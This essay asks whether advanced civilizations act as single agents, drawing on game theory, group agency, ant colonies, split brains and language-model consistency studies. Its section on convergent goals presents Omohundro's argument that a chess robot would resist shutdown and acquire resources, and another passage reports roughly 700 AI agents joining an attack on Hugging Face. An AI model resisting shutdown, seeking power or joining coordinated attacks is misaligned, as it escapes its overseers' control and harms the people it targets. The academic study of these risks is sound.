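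In 2020 Kenneth Wisian, a geophysicist and retired US Air Force general, and the anthropologist John Traphagan argued that merely detecting an extraterrestrial signal could be dangerous. Wisian (2020) summarizes the argument in *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik*. Advanced knowledge from such a signal might allow one country to dominate the rest. Communicating over such distances would take large installations with specialized staff, and he supposes that the world has about a dozen. A superpower might therefore think it could keep its own access and block everyone else's. The result could be espionage, proxy wars, or even a world war over information. He recommends binding treaties, and observatories that several countries run jointly with a guarantee that they will share data.

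Wright and colleagues do not deny that states might behave this way, but think a real monopoly is very unlikely. Detecting an unknown signal takes a large and versatile telescope, but listening to a known one takes only a receiver for the right frequency and a dish that points at the right part of the sky. They estimate the cost at tens of thousands to millions of dollars, and many satellite dishes could be used. A reply from even the nearest star would take at least eight years, and most SETI targets are at least 200 light years away, so rivals would have plenty of time to join in. The message would also have to contain physics new enough to matter but simple enough to use. Medieval scholars, for example, could not have built a nuclear weapon even with a textbook on the subject.

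The political objections from Wright and colleagues matter more for the question of unity. Wisian and Traphagan assume that states want power. Wright and colleagues reply that even realist scholars, who stress power, disagree about why states seek it, and that states also want prestige, which a government would lose by hiding the greatest discovery of the age. Even rivals such as the United States and China share the results of ITER, an international fusion project. Wright and colleagues also question the idea of a national interest, because what leaders call the national interest has often been the interest of the few people who control the nation's army or wealth.

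Both sides agree that leaders could do harm by acting on a false belief that a rival could monopolize the signal. Wright and colleagues therefore warn against Wisian and Traphagan's suggestion to guard observatories like nuclear plants, because the guards would look like evidence of a secret. They prefer open data and better-informed officials.

On the technical question, Wright and colleagues have the better argument. But if they are right, humanity looks even less like one actor. A few governments that controlled all the equipment might at least agree on a reply, but if thousands of people could listen and some could afford a transmitter, humanity might send many contradictory replies. Wright and colleagues hope that shared rules would prevent a scramble, and suggest that humanity as a whole may have interests of its own. It may, but so far it has no institution that can act on them against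 the will of a powerful state.

All this evidence comes from one young civilization, humanity, which has never detected another. It shows that a society can build radio telescopes and send messages to the stars without first becoming unified, so technology alone does not guarantee unity.

### What the single-actor model still explains

Political scientists still treat the state as a single actor, because doing so often explains a great deal. The best example may be James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which he asks why rational states would ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides value.

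Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever wins. The first state can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war, and the second can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is better for both than war, so if they go to war, something must have prevented them from finding such a division or keeping to it.

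One possibility is that the two states disagree about their chances of winning. If the first state thinks it has an 80% chance, it will demand at least 70. If the second thinks the first has only a 50% chance, it will concede no more than 60. They could compare evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and hide its weaknesses.

Another possibility is that neither state can trust the other's promises. Suppose the prize yields 100 in each of ten decades, each side would lose 10 by fighting, and the first state's chance of victory will fall from 60% to 20% after the first decade. If it fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 1,000 − 10 = 590. If it waits, its rival will later concede at most 0.2 × 900 + 10 = 190 to avoid a war. Even if the rival gave up the entire prize for the first decade, the first state would end up with only 290. The rival would promise more, but the first state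 attacks because nothing could make the rival keep that promise once it was stronger.

Fearon also considers prizes that the two sides cannot divide, though he thinks states can usually find a way to compensate each other. None of these explanations involves factions, offices or elections. The problem of promises would also apply to an old civilization watching a young one grow, which is the kind of fear behind the dark forest. If two perfectly unified civilizations could fight for this reason, internal politics is not needed to explain the danger.

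Fearon notes that war can be rational for leaders who enjoy its benefits while others bear its costs, but he sets such cases aside to see what unified states would do. Suppose that, in the first example, the leader of the first state bears none of the cost of war and would value the glory of winning at 25. For him, war is worth 0.6 × 125 = 75, which is more than the 70 that the other side would concede to avoid it. He will therefore choose war, although the single-actor model predicts a peaceful deal.

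### When a dispute shows on the outside

Lane can accept most of this. Lane says only that a civilization would act as one in its *external* activities, and many disputes stay internal. Kennedy's advisers argued for days, but other countries saw a single blockade. A dispute counts against Lane's assumption only if it changes what outsiders see, and the clearest cases are those where part of the agent can affect the outside world on its own.

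During the Cuban missile crisis, on 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot. Khrushchev had not authorized it, but the Americans had to consider whether Moscow had decided to escalate. A civilization with distant probes or colonies would face this problem constantly.

Internal disputes also become visible when control of policy changes hands. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again. A single set of goals would explain this record poorly. The country stayed in NATO throughout, as it has since 1949, because enough people in both parties supported the alliance. So a state can be a unified actor on one subject and not on another, and a civilization might agree about survival while fighting about contact.

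Inconsistent behaviour is still poor evidence of a divided agent. Khrushchev sent Kennedy two letters during the Cuban missile crisis. The first, which arrived on 26 October, offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The second, a day later, also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Some of Kennedy's advisers suspected that hardliners in Moscow had overruled Khrushchev. *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), a history by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali based on Soviet records, found that Khrushchev himself had decided to ask for more because an American attack now seemed less likely.

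Another reason Lane expects steady behaviour is that he thinks members of an advanced civilization would live for a very long time and care more about the distant future, which would make the civilization stable and far-sighted. Long lives might reduce the changes of leadership that make human policy swing back and forth. But they could also preserve feuds. Two hostile factions could stay in a stable balance without agreeing, and one might wait ten thousand years for the other to weaken.

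The concealment that Lane predicts also requires more unity than most policies, since a single faction could end it. In his earlier manuscript, Lane argues that if just one civilization came to believe in the dark forest, all the others would be living in one whether they believed in it or not. Similarly, if one faction within a civilization is able and willing to attack the civilization's neighbours, those neighbours are in danger even if every other faction wants peace.

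## Unity as a matter of degree

The United States has been consistent about NATO but not about the Paris agreement, so it is hard to say simply whether it is a single actor. Some philosophers and biologists think this is normal. They treat unity as a matter of degree, much as coherence can be one dimension of agency, and look for the mechanisms that produce it. Other researchers have tested how unified particular systems are, including ant colonies, people with split brains and language models.

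### Letting the reasons decide

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit describe an agent as a system that has beliefs and goals and can act on its beliefs to achieve its goals. Their simplest example is a small robot that looks for fallen cylinders on a table and sets them upright. A group can be an agent in the same sense, but its beliefs and goals have to fit together. Voting on every question separately doesn't ensure this, since majority judgments can be inconsistent even when each member's judgments are consistent.

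List and Pettit suggest that a group vote only on certain questions and let the answers to the others follow from those votes. Pettit had earlier shown why this matters over time, with the example of a political party that decides one issue after another. Suppose the party has three equal wings and has promised to balance its budget:

| Wing | March: raise taxes? | June: spend more on defence? | September: cut other spending? |
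|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | No | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | Yes | No |

The party can't keep all three majority decisions and its promise. In September it can follow its members and break its word, or it can follow its earlier decisions and announce cuts that two of its three wings oppose. If it regularly broke its word, other parties would have little reason to make agreements with it. Announcing the cuts would give it a policy that nobody could have discovered by polling its members about cuts. In this sense a group agent can have a mind of its own, although only its members do any thinking.

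The order of the group's decisions then matters. If the party had voted on cuts first and taxes second, it would have rejected both and had to give up the extra defence spending. An outsider would need to know this order, as with the three factions' votes on contact.

This consistency can require members to act on judgments they reject, as it would for two of the three agencies that voted on the alien fleet. Members therefore have a reason to misreport their opinions. If the observatory cares only about avoiding a false alarm, it can pretend to think that the aliens can't attack. The embassy already thinks so, so the two would form a majority and the group would conclude that there is no threat. The method therefore works well only if members care about answering each question honestly or can't foresee how their answers will affect the group's conclusion.

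Voting on the reasons can also make the group better at recognizing real threats. Suppose each agency has an 80% chance of being right about each of the two reasons, and all these judgments are independent. If the strangers are a threat, the majority has a 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% chance of being right about each reason and an 80.3% chance of being right about both. If the agencies vote only on the conclusion, each has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of recognizing the threat, and the majority has a 70.5% chance. But if the strangers can attack and don't intend to, voting on the reasons gives a false alarm 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for voting on the conclusion.

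A group can use this method for some subjects and not for others. A political party might insist on a consistent budget but let its members vote as they like on questions of conscience. It would then be an agent on the budget, but little more than a collection of people on those questions.

Companies also differ widely in how far they are agents independent of their individual members, as Kuipers (2012) argues in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*. A tiny company's goals can't usefully be separated from its owner's. But Apple forced out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which it couldn't have done if he and the company had been the same agent. Kuipers accepts that this was some managers defeating another, but thinks their political struggle was also how the company made its decision, much as competition between groups of neurons can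 settle what a person does. The example shows that Apple was independent of Jobs but not that it was unified, because a company torn between two factions could also lose its founder.

### How far the duty to be consistent extends

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), the philosopher Carol Rovane argues that an agent is whatever commits itself to rational unity, which means making its beliefs consistent, weighing all its aims against one another, and acting on the result. A person who discovers that she has contradictory beliefs has made a mistake she ought to correct, but two strangers who disagree have no such duty. Rovane places the boundary of an agent where this duty ends.

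That boundary need not match the boundary of a human body. Two scientists who write a book together might share all their evidence and argue until they agree on every claim. If they treat any remaining contradiction as a mistake they must fix together, they may form one agent for the purposes of the book. Conversely, a spy might live for decades with two sets of friends, aims and plans, and never weigh one life against the other. Rovane would allow that this one human being contains two agents.

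Korsgaard would reply that the spy has only one body, so the two lives have to be reconciled. But that requires only coordination. Two people who share a car have to agree on who drives it on Monday, but not on what makes a good life. On Rovane's view, deeper unity is necessary only when a project requires it, so whether to become one agent is partly a matter of choice.

On Rovane's account, an agent can be quite inconsistent and still be one agent, because it can be fully committed to unity while achieving only part of it. Most people, for example, have some contradictory beliefs but are embarrassed when somebody points them out.

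The commitment seems to need somebody to make it, but before the two scientists had a joint point of view, there was no joint agent to do so. Rovane could answer that the scientists begin the process as two agents and that their joint deliberation later sustains it. Human beings don't start life by making a commitment either.

The account is also hard to apply from a distance, because an observer can't see a commitment directly, but an observer can sometimes see whether a system corrects itself. When a minister contradicts official policy and the government makes him withdraw the statement, it is treating the contradiction as its own problem. If an extraterrestrial civilization sent two conflicting messages and then a correction, that would be some evidence of a commitment to unity. But the criterion excludes systems that can't commit themselves to anything, and some of these, such as ant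 colonies, are highly unified.

### Cooperation and conflict in living things

All organisms descend from simpler units that joined together and now cooperate with almost no conflict. In *Beyond society*, the biologists Queller and Strassmann (2009) propose to define organisms by this near-unanimous cooperation, a criterion that does not depend on commitments. They rate a group on two scales, one for how much its parts cooperate and one for how much they conflict. A mouse rates high on cooperation and low on conflict. A human city also has a great deal of cooperation but much more conflict, so it is a society rather than an organism.

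Separate scales for cooperation and conflict are useful because a lack of conflict is not enough for unity. Grazing animals that share a large field may have hardly any conflicts and also do almost nothing together. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* concludes that being an organism comes in degrees, and that a group is more of an organism when its members cooperate more and conflict less.

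*Beyond society* also lists traits that biologists often use to define organisms but that its survey of cases suggests are not essential. These include being in one piece, being indivisible, having closely related parts, and having parts of the same species. Under this definition, a civilization could therefore be highly unified even if it were spread over several planets or consisted of both living beings and machines.

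Parts can become unified by having the same interests. An animal's body usually grows from a single cell, so its cells have nearly identical genes and gain nothing, in evolutionary terms, by competing with one another. Cancer cells are an exception because their genes have changed. *Multicellularity in animals* describes a similar mechanism in insects. Colonies with permanently sterile workers evolved only where a queen mated with a single male for life. A worker in such a colony has an average relatedness of 0.5 to her mother's offspring, the same as she would have to her own. She therefore passes on more of her genes by helping her mother whenever she can raise slightly more siblings than offspring. If the mother had two mates and used their sperm equally, the worker's average relatedness to her siblings would be 0.375, and she would have to raise 0.5 / 0.375 ≈ 1.33 siblings for every offspring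 she gave up to break even.

Enforcement can produce unity where interests differ. Honeybee queens now mate with many males. Their workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. The biologist Francis Ratnieks worked out in 1988 when workers should tolerate one another's eggs. A worker's relatedness to a son of the queen is 0.25. Her average relatedness to another worker's son is:

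r = 0.125 + 0.25/n

Here n is the number of the queen's mates, each of whom fathers an equal share of the workers. If n is 1, r is 0.375, so a worker should prefer her sisters' sons to the queen's. If n is 10, r is 0.15, and she should prefer the queen's sons. Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher found that honeybee workers do eat nearly all the eggs other workers lay. Each worker would still pass on more of her genes through her own sons, to whom her relatedness is 0.5, but the others prevent it. The colony's behaviour is unified because its members police each other, although their interests still differ.

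A civilization could be unified in either way, and an observer might not be able to tell which. The difference matters when conditions change. If a honeybee colony loses its queen and cannot raise another, many workers start to lay eggs and the policing breaks down. *Contextual organismality* criticizes assigning a group to a single point on a graph of cooperation and conflict for a similar reason. The point suggests that the group's unity is fixed, but ecological conditions can strengthen or dissolve it.

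Conflict can also appear after a group has formed. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* concludes that the first multicellular organisms had no internal conflict, since they were small groups of cloned cells, but that later ones did. Social insects had conflicts from the beginning. So a civilization that began with closely shared interests might still need ways to settle disputes as it grew.

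### Agents at two levels

If a colony and its workers are both agents to some degree, a theory should be able to describe both at once. Jan Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, argues that no good mathematical theory does so yet. He is interested in systems in which it is useful to take Dennett's intentional stance toward the whole and also toward its parts, such as companies and their departments. He has three requirements:

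- **The same type at every level.** If the members are agents, the theory should represent the group as an agent too. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would not qualify.
- **Enough detail for real cases.** The levels should be able to have different beliefs and come into conflict, and the whole should be able to gain agency at the expense of its parts.
- **Intentions.** The theory should represent what agents want and believe as well as what they do. It should allow goals about other levels, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal.

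Harsanyi's theorem arguably meets the requirement about types, since it gives the group a utility function like its members'. But the group's function is only a weighted sum of theirs, so it can't represent a company that wants to change its employees. Kulveit likes that active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes nearly everything as a kind of belief. He would eventually like a theory that can express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts, because a person can deal with conflicting desires by suppressing some or by finding a compromise that satisfies them all. He also suggests that an AI system may contain parts that track different objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

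A review published with *Hierarchical Agency* offers a simple model of the difference between individual and collective intent. It treats a decision as intentional if some set of goals and beliefs would make it the single best choice. Suppose each of two agents can choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin, and both toss. Each toss can be intentional by itself. For example, an agent might want its result to match the other's and believe the other would foresee any fixed choice and do the opposite. A fixed choice would then never succeed, but a toss would succeed half the time.

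We can also treat the two agents as one. The double toss makes all four results equally likely, so its expected utility is the average utility of the four results. Choosing the best result directly would always be at least as good. No goal makes the double toss the single best choice, so the pair has no collective intent, even though each agent has its own intent. If both had chosen heads, they could have had collective intent as well, since a single agent might want exactly that result.

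This model shows that individual and collective intent can differ, but it gives only a yes-or-no result for each group, not a measure of how unified the group is. The review also describes the model as extremely simplistic. For now, the best evidence about degrees of unity comes from experiments.

### Colonies that choose more consistently than their members

Acorn ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in colonies small enough to fit inside a nutshell. When something destroys their nest, scouts look for a new one, and the colony has to choose it together. Researchers can therefore compare a colony's choices with those of individual ants.

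In an experiment that Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt published in 2009, ant colonies chose between two artificial nests. Nest A was dark inside, which ants like, but had a large entrance that would be hard to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but was too bright. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that 26 colonies split about equally between the two. The researchers then added a decoy, such as a nest like B but even brighter. In many animals, including humans, that decoy would shift choices towards B, but the colonies' choices didn't change.

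That result left open whether single ants would have made the mistake. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave the same kind of choice to whole colonies and to isolated ants. The isolated ants switched their preference between two nests depending on which decoy they encountered, but the colonies kept the same preference with or without a decoy. So a group can be more consistent than its members, although in Condorcet's cycles consistent members produce an inconsistent group.

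The colony seems to avoid the mistake because most of its scouts never compare nests, whereas an isolated ant has to visit several and compare them. A scout that has found one nest recruits others to it, and recruits more effectively if the nest is good. The recruits do the same, so support for the better nest grows faster.

Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, tested this explanation by timing the choices. If an ant compares nests, choosing between two should take longer than accepting a single nest. If support for each nest builds up separately, the choice is a race between them, and adding a second nest should make it faster on average.

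A small example shows why. Suppose a colony would take 60 or 120 minutes to accept a good nest by itself, with equal probability, and 90 or 180 minutes to accept a poor one. The averages are 90 and 135 minutes. With both nests available, the faster process wins:

| Good nest | Poor nest | Colony chooses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | Good | 60 |
| 60 | 180 | Good | 60 |
| 120 | 90 | Poor | 90 |
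| 120 | 180 | Good | 120 |

The average time falls to 82.5 minutes. The poor nest wins only when it is unusually quick, so choosing it takes 90 minutes instead of the usual 135. The time to choose the good nest falls much less, from 90 minutes to 80.

The ants behaved roughly as this explanation predicts. Isolated ants took longer to choose with two nests than with one, while colonies took less time. Colonies that chose the poor nest did so faster than when it was the only nest, but the time they took to choose the good nest did not differ detectably. Colonies were no more accurate than isolated ants in this experiment, choosing the poor nest about 18% of the time compared with about 16%. But in earlier work that Sasaki and colleagues mention, isolated ants chose almost at random when the number of nests rose from two to eight, while colonies did as well as before.

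These experiments are limited because worker ants rarely decide anything alone in nature, so an isolated ant has to do a job that a group normally shares. Colonies also aren't always better than individuals. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* mentions an experiment in which colonies did better than individuals on a difficult comparison but worse on an easy one. A likely reason is that recruitment can commit a colony to a poor nest that happened to attract the first scouts.

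More importantly, the ants all want a good nest. The experiments show how a group can combine what its members know without a central decision-maker, but not how it could reconcile members who want different things. Lane's civilization might combine its members' knowledge very well and still be unable to decide whether to contact strangers.

### A single body that chooses inconsistently

*Physarum*, the slime mould from the trap experiment, is one cell, so it might seem more unified than an ant colony. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested whether its choices are consistent. Slime moulds like food but avoid light, so the researchers could make them trade one off against the other. According to Discover, one option had 3% oatmeal in the dark and another had 5% in the light. A third option, the decoy, had only 1%.

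The moulds' preferences were not circular, but they did depend on the decoy. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* reports that hungry moulds more often chose the food they already liked when the decoy, an inferior food, was also available. The moulds therefore passed one test of consistent preferences and failed another, and an observer who used only one of the tests would have reached a different conclusion.

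*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* traces the results for both the mould and the colony to the way these systems reinforce a choice once it has begun to attract support. A given strength of reinforcement can work well for two options and badly for three, so the same system may look rational in one experiment and irrational in another without any change in its unity. The results therefore don't show that the mould is divided and the colony is not.

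Changing one's preference because of a decoy may not be a mistake. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal which gets as much food as possible over time can have circular preferences or respond to decoys, because the options available now may indicate what will be available soon. Similarly, a diner might reasonably order the chicken instead of the fish after noticing something on the menu that suggests a careless kitchen. The slime mould experiment therefore shows that a single body does not guarantee choices that fit a fixed ranking, but it can't show that the mould has conflicting goals.

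### Two hemispheres in one person

Experiments on people with split brains come closer to testing whether one agent has become two. Surgeons used to separate the hemispheres to treat severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half of the visual field and mostly controls the opposite hand, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. In classic experiments by Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga, a patient shown a picture on the left would say he had seen nothing, but could pick out the matching object with his left hand. Many people concluded that the operation had produced two minds.

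Yair Pinto and colleagues questioned this in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). They asked two patients to look at the middle of a screen while shapes appeared on either side, and to report whether they had seen anything and where it was, using speech, the left hand or the right hand. The patients could do this for shapes almost anywhere on the screen with any of the three. If there were two separate agents, each hand should have done well only for shapes on its own side, and speech only for shapes on the right.

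But the patients could not reliably say whether two shapes on opposite sides of the visual field were the same. Pinto and colleagues concluded that each patient had divided perception but was still a single conscious agent, able to respond to both halves of the field.

Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and others objected that two agents could produce the same results by helping each other. Each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side of the body. The hemispheres can also cue each other through movements, as Korsgaard noted. Some information may travel through deeper parts of the brain that the surgeons did not cut. Pinto and colleagues doubt that cues could convey positions so precisely, but cues are difficult to rule out completely. Two patients also may not be typical of others.

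Both sides accept that the patients can act in a unified way while some of their perceptions remain separate. They disagree about whether each patient is one conscious subject or two, and behaviour may not settle that. For someone who only wants to predict what an agent will do, the point of agreement is more useful. A little communication between the parts may be enough to unify action on simple tasks, even if much of what each part knows never reaches the other.

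Unity may also not fall steadily as connections disappear. In 2025 Tyler Santander and colleagues reported that a small remaining part of the connection between the brain's hemispheres, at the back of the brain, could keep their activity well coordinated. If civilizations are similar, a few reliable channels between distant colonies might matter more than the total amount of communication. But the long communication delays between colonies make this comparison weak.

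### Consistency in language models

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions without it retaining any memory of the earlier ones, which is impossible with a person or a state. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used this to test whether models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first.

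They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the difference into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time.

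These utilities fit the answers of more capable models better. More capable models also gave more decisive answers, and their preferences among gambles came closer to expected utility. A model choosing at random would have circular preferences among three outcomes a quarter of the time, because 2 of the 8 possible sets of answers are circular. The largest models had circular preferences less than 1% of the time.

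This is good evidence that capable models answer such questions consistently, but weaker evidence that they have unified goals. The models had to choose one of the two outcomes, so the test could hide gaps in their preferences. Wentworth's pizza committee would also have to give some answer if it could not refuse. If a model picks whichever option comes first, averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent, but it may have no view about the outcomes at all. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the cultural values models appear to have can change with the format of the questions. A model could also consistently say that it prefers an outcome without ever acting to bring it about.

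*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, studies what models do when they fail. A model might fail because it consistently pursues the wrong thing, or because its behaviour varies unpredictably from one attempt to the next. The paper separates these with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1. An observer could predict the first model's mistakes but not the second's.

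Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors generally became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more coherent than smaller ones or were less coherent. This suggests a capable AI system might fail more like an industrial accident than like an agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which are far less capable than the best models of late 2026, so the trend may not have continued.

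Incoherence is also easy to misread because it is the proportion of error due to variance. Suppose training reduces a model's squared bias from 8 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 2. Its incoherence rises from 33% to 67%, even though both bias and variance have fallen. Variation in answers also does not necessarily mean variation in goals, since a chess player may try different moves in the same position while always wanting to win.

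Mazeika and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues. A model may have stable preferences when it answers a short question and still behave inconsistently over a long task, just as a person can have firm opinions about health and an erratic diet. Lane's assumption requires a civilization to act as a single actor over a long period, and studies of short answers therefore can't establish that a system will do this.

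Many AI systems also consist of several models or programs working together. Boer and Sileno explain in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* that researchers originally developed such systems partly to give the appearance of a single agent. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, contained many question-answering components that competed to produce the best answer, but viewers saw one contestant. The designers created this unity by deciding how the components would compete and letting the system give only one answer. Unity can also arise without such a design and remain incomplete. The evaluation organization METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined a common effort to attack the company Hugging Face.

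## What can still be predicted about an intelligence that may be divided

An observer who knows nothing about a civilization doesn't know how unified it is. Arguments about how it would behave usually start from goals that almost any agent would have and end with a policy that the whole civilization follows. The goals can apply to a faction as well as to a civilization, but the conclusion is riskier because it treats many agents as one. Some conclusions depend on that assumption much more than others.

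### Goals that almost any agent would have

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), with the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Nobody has programmed it to value its survival, but it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess. It also has reasons to acquire more computers, which would help it find better moves, and to protect its goal, since a future version that preferred poetry would play less chess.

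Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares put the point about resources into mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their model divides the universe into regions, and an agent can take resources from one region and use them in another. If the agent is indifferent to a region that yields more than the agent spends on extraction, it will strip that region and use the surplus in the regions it cares about, even if it has no hostility toward whoever lives there.

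*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. A small example shows why many agents would seek it. Suppose a machine can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, there is a 75% chance that it will stay on.

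*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls an instrumental goal *strictly* convergent if a randomly chosen agent is more likely to pursue it than not, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent is almost certain to. In the example, staying on is strictly but not absolutely convergent. Lane claims that any rational agent would seek to preserve itself and acquire resources, which is close to claiming absolute convergence. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also studied agents with random desires, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that they tend to protect their desires, keep their options open and leave less to chance, but have no general tendency to acquire resources.

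How far an agent will pursue a goal also matters. Most people want some money without wanting all of it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that an argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, a much stronger claim than that they would pursue some power. Lane's argument has a similar gap, because self-preservation gives a civilization a reason to guard against its neighbours, but destroying them goes much further.

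*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concludes that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. An ancient civilization that has found a young one may have that chance, but a faction that has to live with ninety-nine others does not. Division therefore weakens even this first part of the argument a little.

### From two goals to a hidden watcher

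Lane calls his theory the dual-goals hypothesis because he derives a civilization's behaviour from two goals, self-preservation and acquiring resources.

1. An advanced civilization can make any material thing at home for less than it would cost to bring it from another star. Information is worth fetching, though, especially from planets with life, because no theory would predict the details of a foreign biology or culture.
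2. The civilization can avoid most natural disasters, so the worst remaining threats are other civilizations. Human technology took only a few centuries to develop, and artificial general intelligence could make later advances even faster. A harmless neighbour may therefore not stay harmless for long.
3. Telescopes can't reveal everything about a distant planet or stop an attack from it. The civilization therefore sends out probes that copy themselves, and some of them settle near inhabited planets.
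4. The probes hide. If the inhabitants noticed them, they could interfere, demand information in return, or tell a more powerful civilization where the probes came from. They might also start to imitate the visitors, which would make their own culture less informative.
5. Each probe keeps collecting information until the danger from the planet exceeds the value of what it is learning. It then "terminates" the local civilization, by which Lane means whatever action would remove the threat, possibly short of extinction.

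This would explain why astronomers hear nothing and why humanity, which does not yet threaten anyone, still exists. In his earlier manuscript, Lane also treats the two instrumental goals as the civilization's only goals, because its ultimate goals are unlikely to affect us unless they specifically concern less advanced civilizations.

### The same steps with factions

If the civilization is divided, each faction has its own reasons to survive, and these can conflict with the survival of the whole. Suppose a reform would raise the civilization's chance of lasting another thousand years from 90% to 99%, but would abolish the office through which one faction works. If the civilization survives, the faction can achieve 10 units of its goal with the office and 2 without it. It expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 units if it blocks the reform and 0.99 × 2 ≈ 2 if it doesn't. A faction that cares only about its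 own goal will block the reform, even though this leaves the civilization less likely to survive.

Factions also have a reason to acquire resources, but they can take those resources from each other. A faction that gathers valuable information about strangers may hide it from its rivals. An outsider could still expect someone in the civilization to want information, but could not expect the civilization to pool what it learned and act on it.

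Lane's decision to ignore ultimate goals also becomes harder to defend. A single actor may well have no goals that involve younger civilizations, but among many factions, at least one is more likely to want to protect them, convert them or enjoy their company. Such a faction might reveal itself even if doing so was dangerous.

Finally, the factions may disagree about how much danger to accept. Lane quotes US vice president Dick Cheney, who said in 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. If one armed faction takes this attitude toward Earth, it could attack us even if all the others are willing to wait.

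### When all must comply and when one is enough

Some of Lane's predictions come true only if every capable part of the civilization cooperates, while others need only one part to act.

| Prediction | Whose cooperation it needs | Effect of division |
|---|---|---|
| The civilization never sends a signal | Every part with a strong enough transmitter | Less likely |
| It founds no colonies | Every part with a suitable ship | Less likely |
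| It spares a planet that is still harmless | Every part with a weapon in range | Less likely |
| It gathers information about the planet | One part with a probe | More likely |
| It attacks | One part with a weapon in range | More likely |

The imagined civilization with 1,000 independent transmitters was almost certain to break its silence within a century, but far fewer would make a signal likely. If 100 factions each have an independent 1% chance of sending a signal, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 500 factions, it is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. A prediction of silence based only on each faction's 99% chance of staying silent would probably be wrong in either case.

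The same numbers make an attack likely. If 100 factions each have a 1% chance of attacking, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. But only factions that can attack count. If only five have suitable weapons, the chance falls to about 5%. To use this reasoning, an observer needs to know how many factions a civilization has and which of them have weapons and transmitters.

Division can lead to an attack even if all the factions want the same thing. Suppose they agree to strike a planet only if its danger reaches 70 on some scale, and its true danger is 50. Each faction estimates the danger independently, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10. One faction alone would overestimate badly enough to attack about 2% of the time. If there are several armed factions and any of them can attack alone, the highest estimate determines whether the planet is struck. The chance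 of an attack is 21% with ten such factions and 90% with a hundred. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper.

Lane uses Earth's survival to argue against the dark forest. That survival is also some evidence against there being many armed, independent watchers nearby, but we can't tell from it whether there are a few well-controlled watchers or none.

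### Institutions, enforcement and time

Factions in one civilization seldom decide independently. They may share laws, teachers, news and enemies. Suppose a strong institution keeps everyone silent in nine centuries out of ten, and in the tenth it collapses and each of the 100 factions has a 10% chance of sending a signal. Each faction still has an average chance of 1% per century. But the chance of silence in a given century is now about 90%, with either 100 or 500 factions, whereas it would be 37% if 100 factions decided independently. In the century when the institution collapses, about ten of the 100 factions transmit.

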